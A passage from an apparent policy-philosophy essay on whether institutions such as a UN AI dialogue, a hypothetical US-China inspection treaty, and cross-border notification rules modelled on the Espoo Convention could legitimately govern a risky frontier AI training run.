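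The Dialogue does well on inclusion and openness to critics, and it violates nobody's rights. Its benefits are harder to judge. It is a forum for discussing evidence from a new 40-member scientific panel, which warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. But the panel declined to recommend policies because it feared politicising the evidence. The Dialogue makes no binding rules and cannot inspect laboratories. Its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

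The Dialogue is a reasonably legitimate place to talk, even though it could not stop the 1% run, because the UN's members never gave it that duty. Buchanan and Keohane would call it "duty dumping" to consider the Dialogue illegitimate for this reason, which means assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. A company could not use a friendly reception at the Dialogue as permission for anything.

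Governments also meet elsewhere, but they agree most easily on growth. The US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), presented at a G20 meeting in September, promises voluntary investment in training workers and does not mention catastrophic risk. China has signed up 29 countries to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. Speakers at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more about public image than clear commitments.

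### A treaty with inspectors

Suppose the United States and China created an agency that could refuse to allow the largest training runs. According to the UN's panel, the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds about 15%. The agency could therefore cover most of the largest runs, and American and Chinese developers could no longer cite each other as a reason to hurry. No company or single government can offer that, so the agency would do very well on comparative benefit.

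Integrity would depend on whether inspectors could catch cheating. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but Rost points out that there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity to determine how large a training run was, but not how dangerous. A treaty that limited the size of runs might be adequate at first, though it would forbid some large runs that are safe and miss some small ones that are dangerous.

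The nuclear inspection system has two further weaknesses. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, which is about as long as the training run might take. Consequences also come slowly, and the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations only in June 2025, years after the violations. An AI treaty would need a much longer notice period and the power to suspend a run on suspicion while inspectors investigated.

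The agency would do worst on domination. About a fifth of humanity lives in the United States and China, and the other four-fifths would depend on what the two governments agreed. Pettit is hopeful about international institutions only if no country or small group dominates them. The agency would probably still make other countries safer than they are now. They might reasonably support it as a start and press for seats on its board, published reasons for its decisions and a right to bring complaints.

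### Governments that nobody elected

China has no competitive national elections, and its courts answer to the Communist Party. A Chinese permit for the 1% run would therefore lack, even towards Chinese citizens, the authority that an American permit might have towards Americans. Chinese citizens could not vote out the officials who granted it, and would find it hard to organise against them.

A government needs far more standing to impose a danger than to refrain from one. If Chinese leaders signed a treaty forbidding the run, they would not be risking their citizens' lives without asking them, so the lack of elections would matter much less. Their signature would make the treaty more effective, even though it would not show that 1.4 billion people had authorised the agency.

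Buchanan and Keohane's standard fits this view quite well. It presumes the consent of democracies and lets an institution gain legitimacy from the good it does with the help of others. The agency would still have to avoid becoming a tool of repression, for example by refusing to give the names of Chinese whistleblowers to their government.

It is uncertain whether China would sign. Tanner and colleagues report that participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of human-level AI. The participants did note that categories from the international safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction, have entered Chinese AI law.

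The Kenyan farmer can vote in neither the United States nor China, so American elections give her no more control over an American training run than over a Chinese one. Supporters of a faster American programme often claim too much when they say that a democracy should lead. American democracy is a good reason for Americans to trust their own government more than China's, and foreigners may prefer a country with a free press and independent courts, but neither gives foreigners a vote.

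### Countries without a frontier developer

Most people live in countries where nobody trains the most capable models. Their governments can regulate what companies sell there, and the EU is a rich enough market for companies to take its rules seriously. Kenya has much less leverage. If it banned a model, the company would lose few sales and Kenyans would lose the model's benefits, while the danger from its training would remain.

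Their own governments may also have other priorities. The ranking in Geneva suggests that many officials worry more about their countries being left behind than about AI killing people. They may be right to, since poor countries have urgent needs that AI could help to meet. But the farmer then cannot rely on her government to bring a complaint about extinction, and independent campaign groups may have to bring it instead.

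Giving everyone in the world an equal vote is a more ambitious remedy. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects to global democracy partly because people's stakes are unequal. For example, a country that lives by exports has more to lose from bad trade rules than one that hardly trades. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, finds that voluntary agreements between states have an advantage when stakes are unequal, because each state can decide whether to join. When the risk is extinction, however, everyone has a life to lose, so the stakes are unusually equal, and a state that stays out of the agreement can still kill the people of those that joined. The objection to a global vote is therefore weaker for the training run than for trade, although nobody has the means to hold such a vote.

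A more practical remedy already exists for pollution. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station, must notify the countries affected. It must give the public there the same opportunity to comment as its own public and take the comments into account, but it may still go ahead with the project. Most members are European, and the United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

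| Standard | Within one democracy | Among a few AI powers | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Feasible, through regulators and courts | Feasible in part, if inspectors have access | Mostly publicity and criticism |
| Contestability | Feasible; foreigners need a right to take part | Governments can challenge one another | Groups can object but cannot stop a run |
| Public justification | Feasible | Feasible, if the parties publish their reasons | Feasible for reasons, harder for evidence |
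| Fair procedure | Feasible for citizens | Bargaining between unequal powers | Out of reach as an equal vote |
| Good results, fairly shared | Feasible, through taxes and public services | Lower risk for all; benefits mostly for members | Depends on aid and shared access |

An American licensing law could adopt the Espoo rule without waiting for a treaty. It could require the agency to count foreign deaths equally with American ones, publish the company's notice abroad, and let foreign governments and recognised groups challenge the evidence in an American court. Legislators might fear that hostile governments would use these rights to delay American companies, so the court would need the power to dismiss objections unsupported by evidence. Under such a law, a group acting for the farmer could win a case against the run. The following year, however, Congress could repeal her right to sue,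 unless a treaty prevented it.
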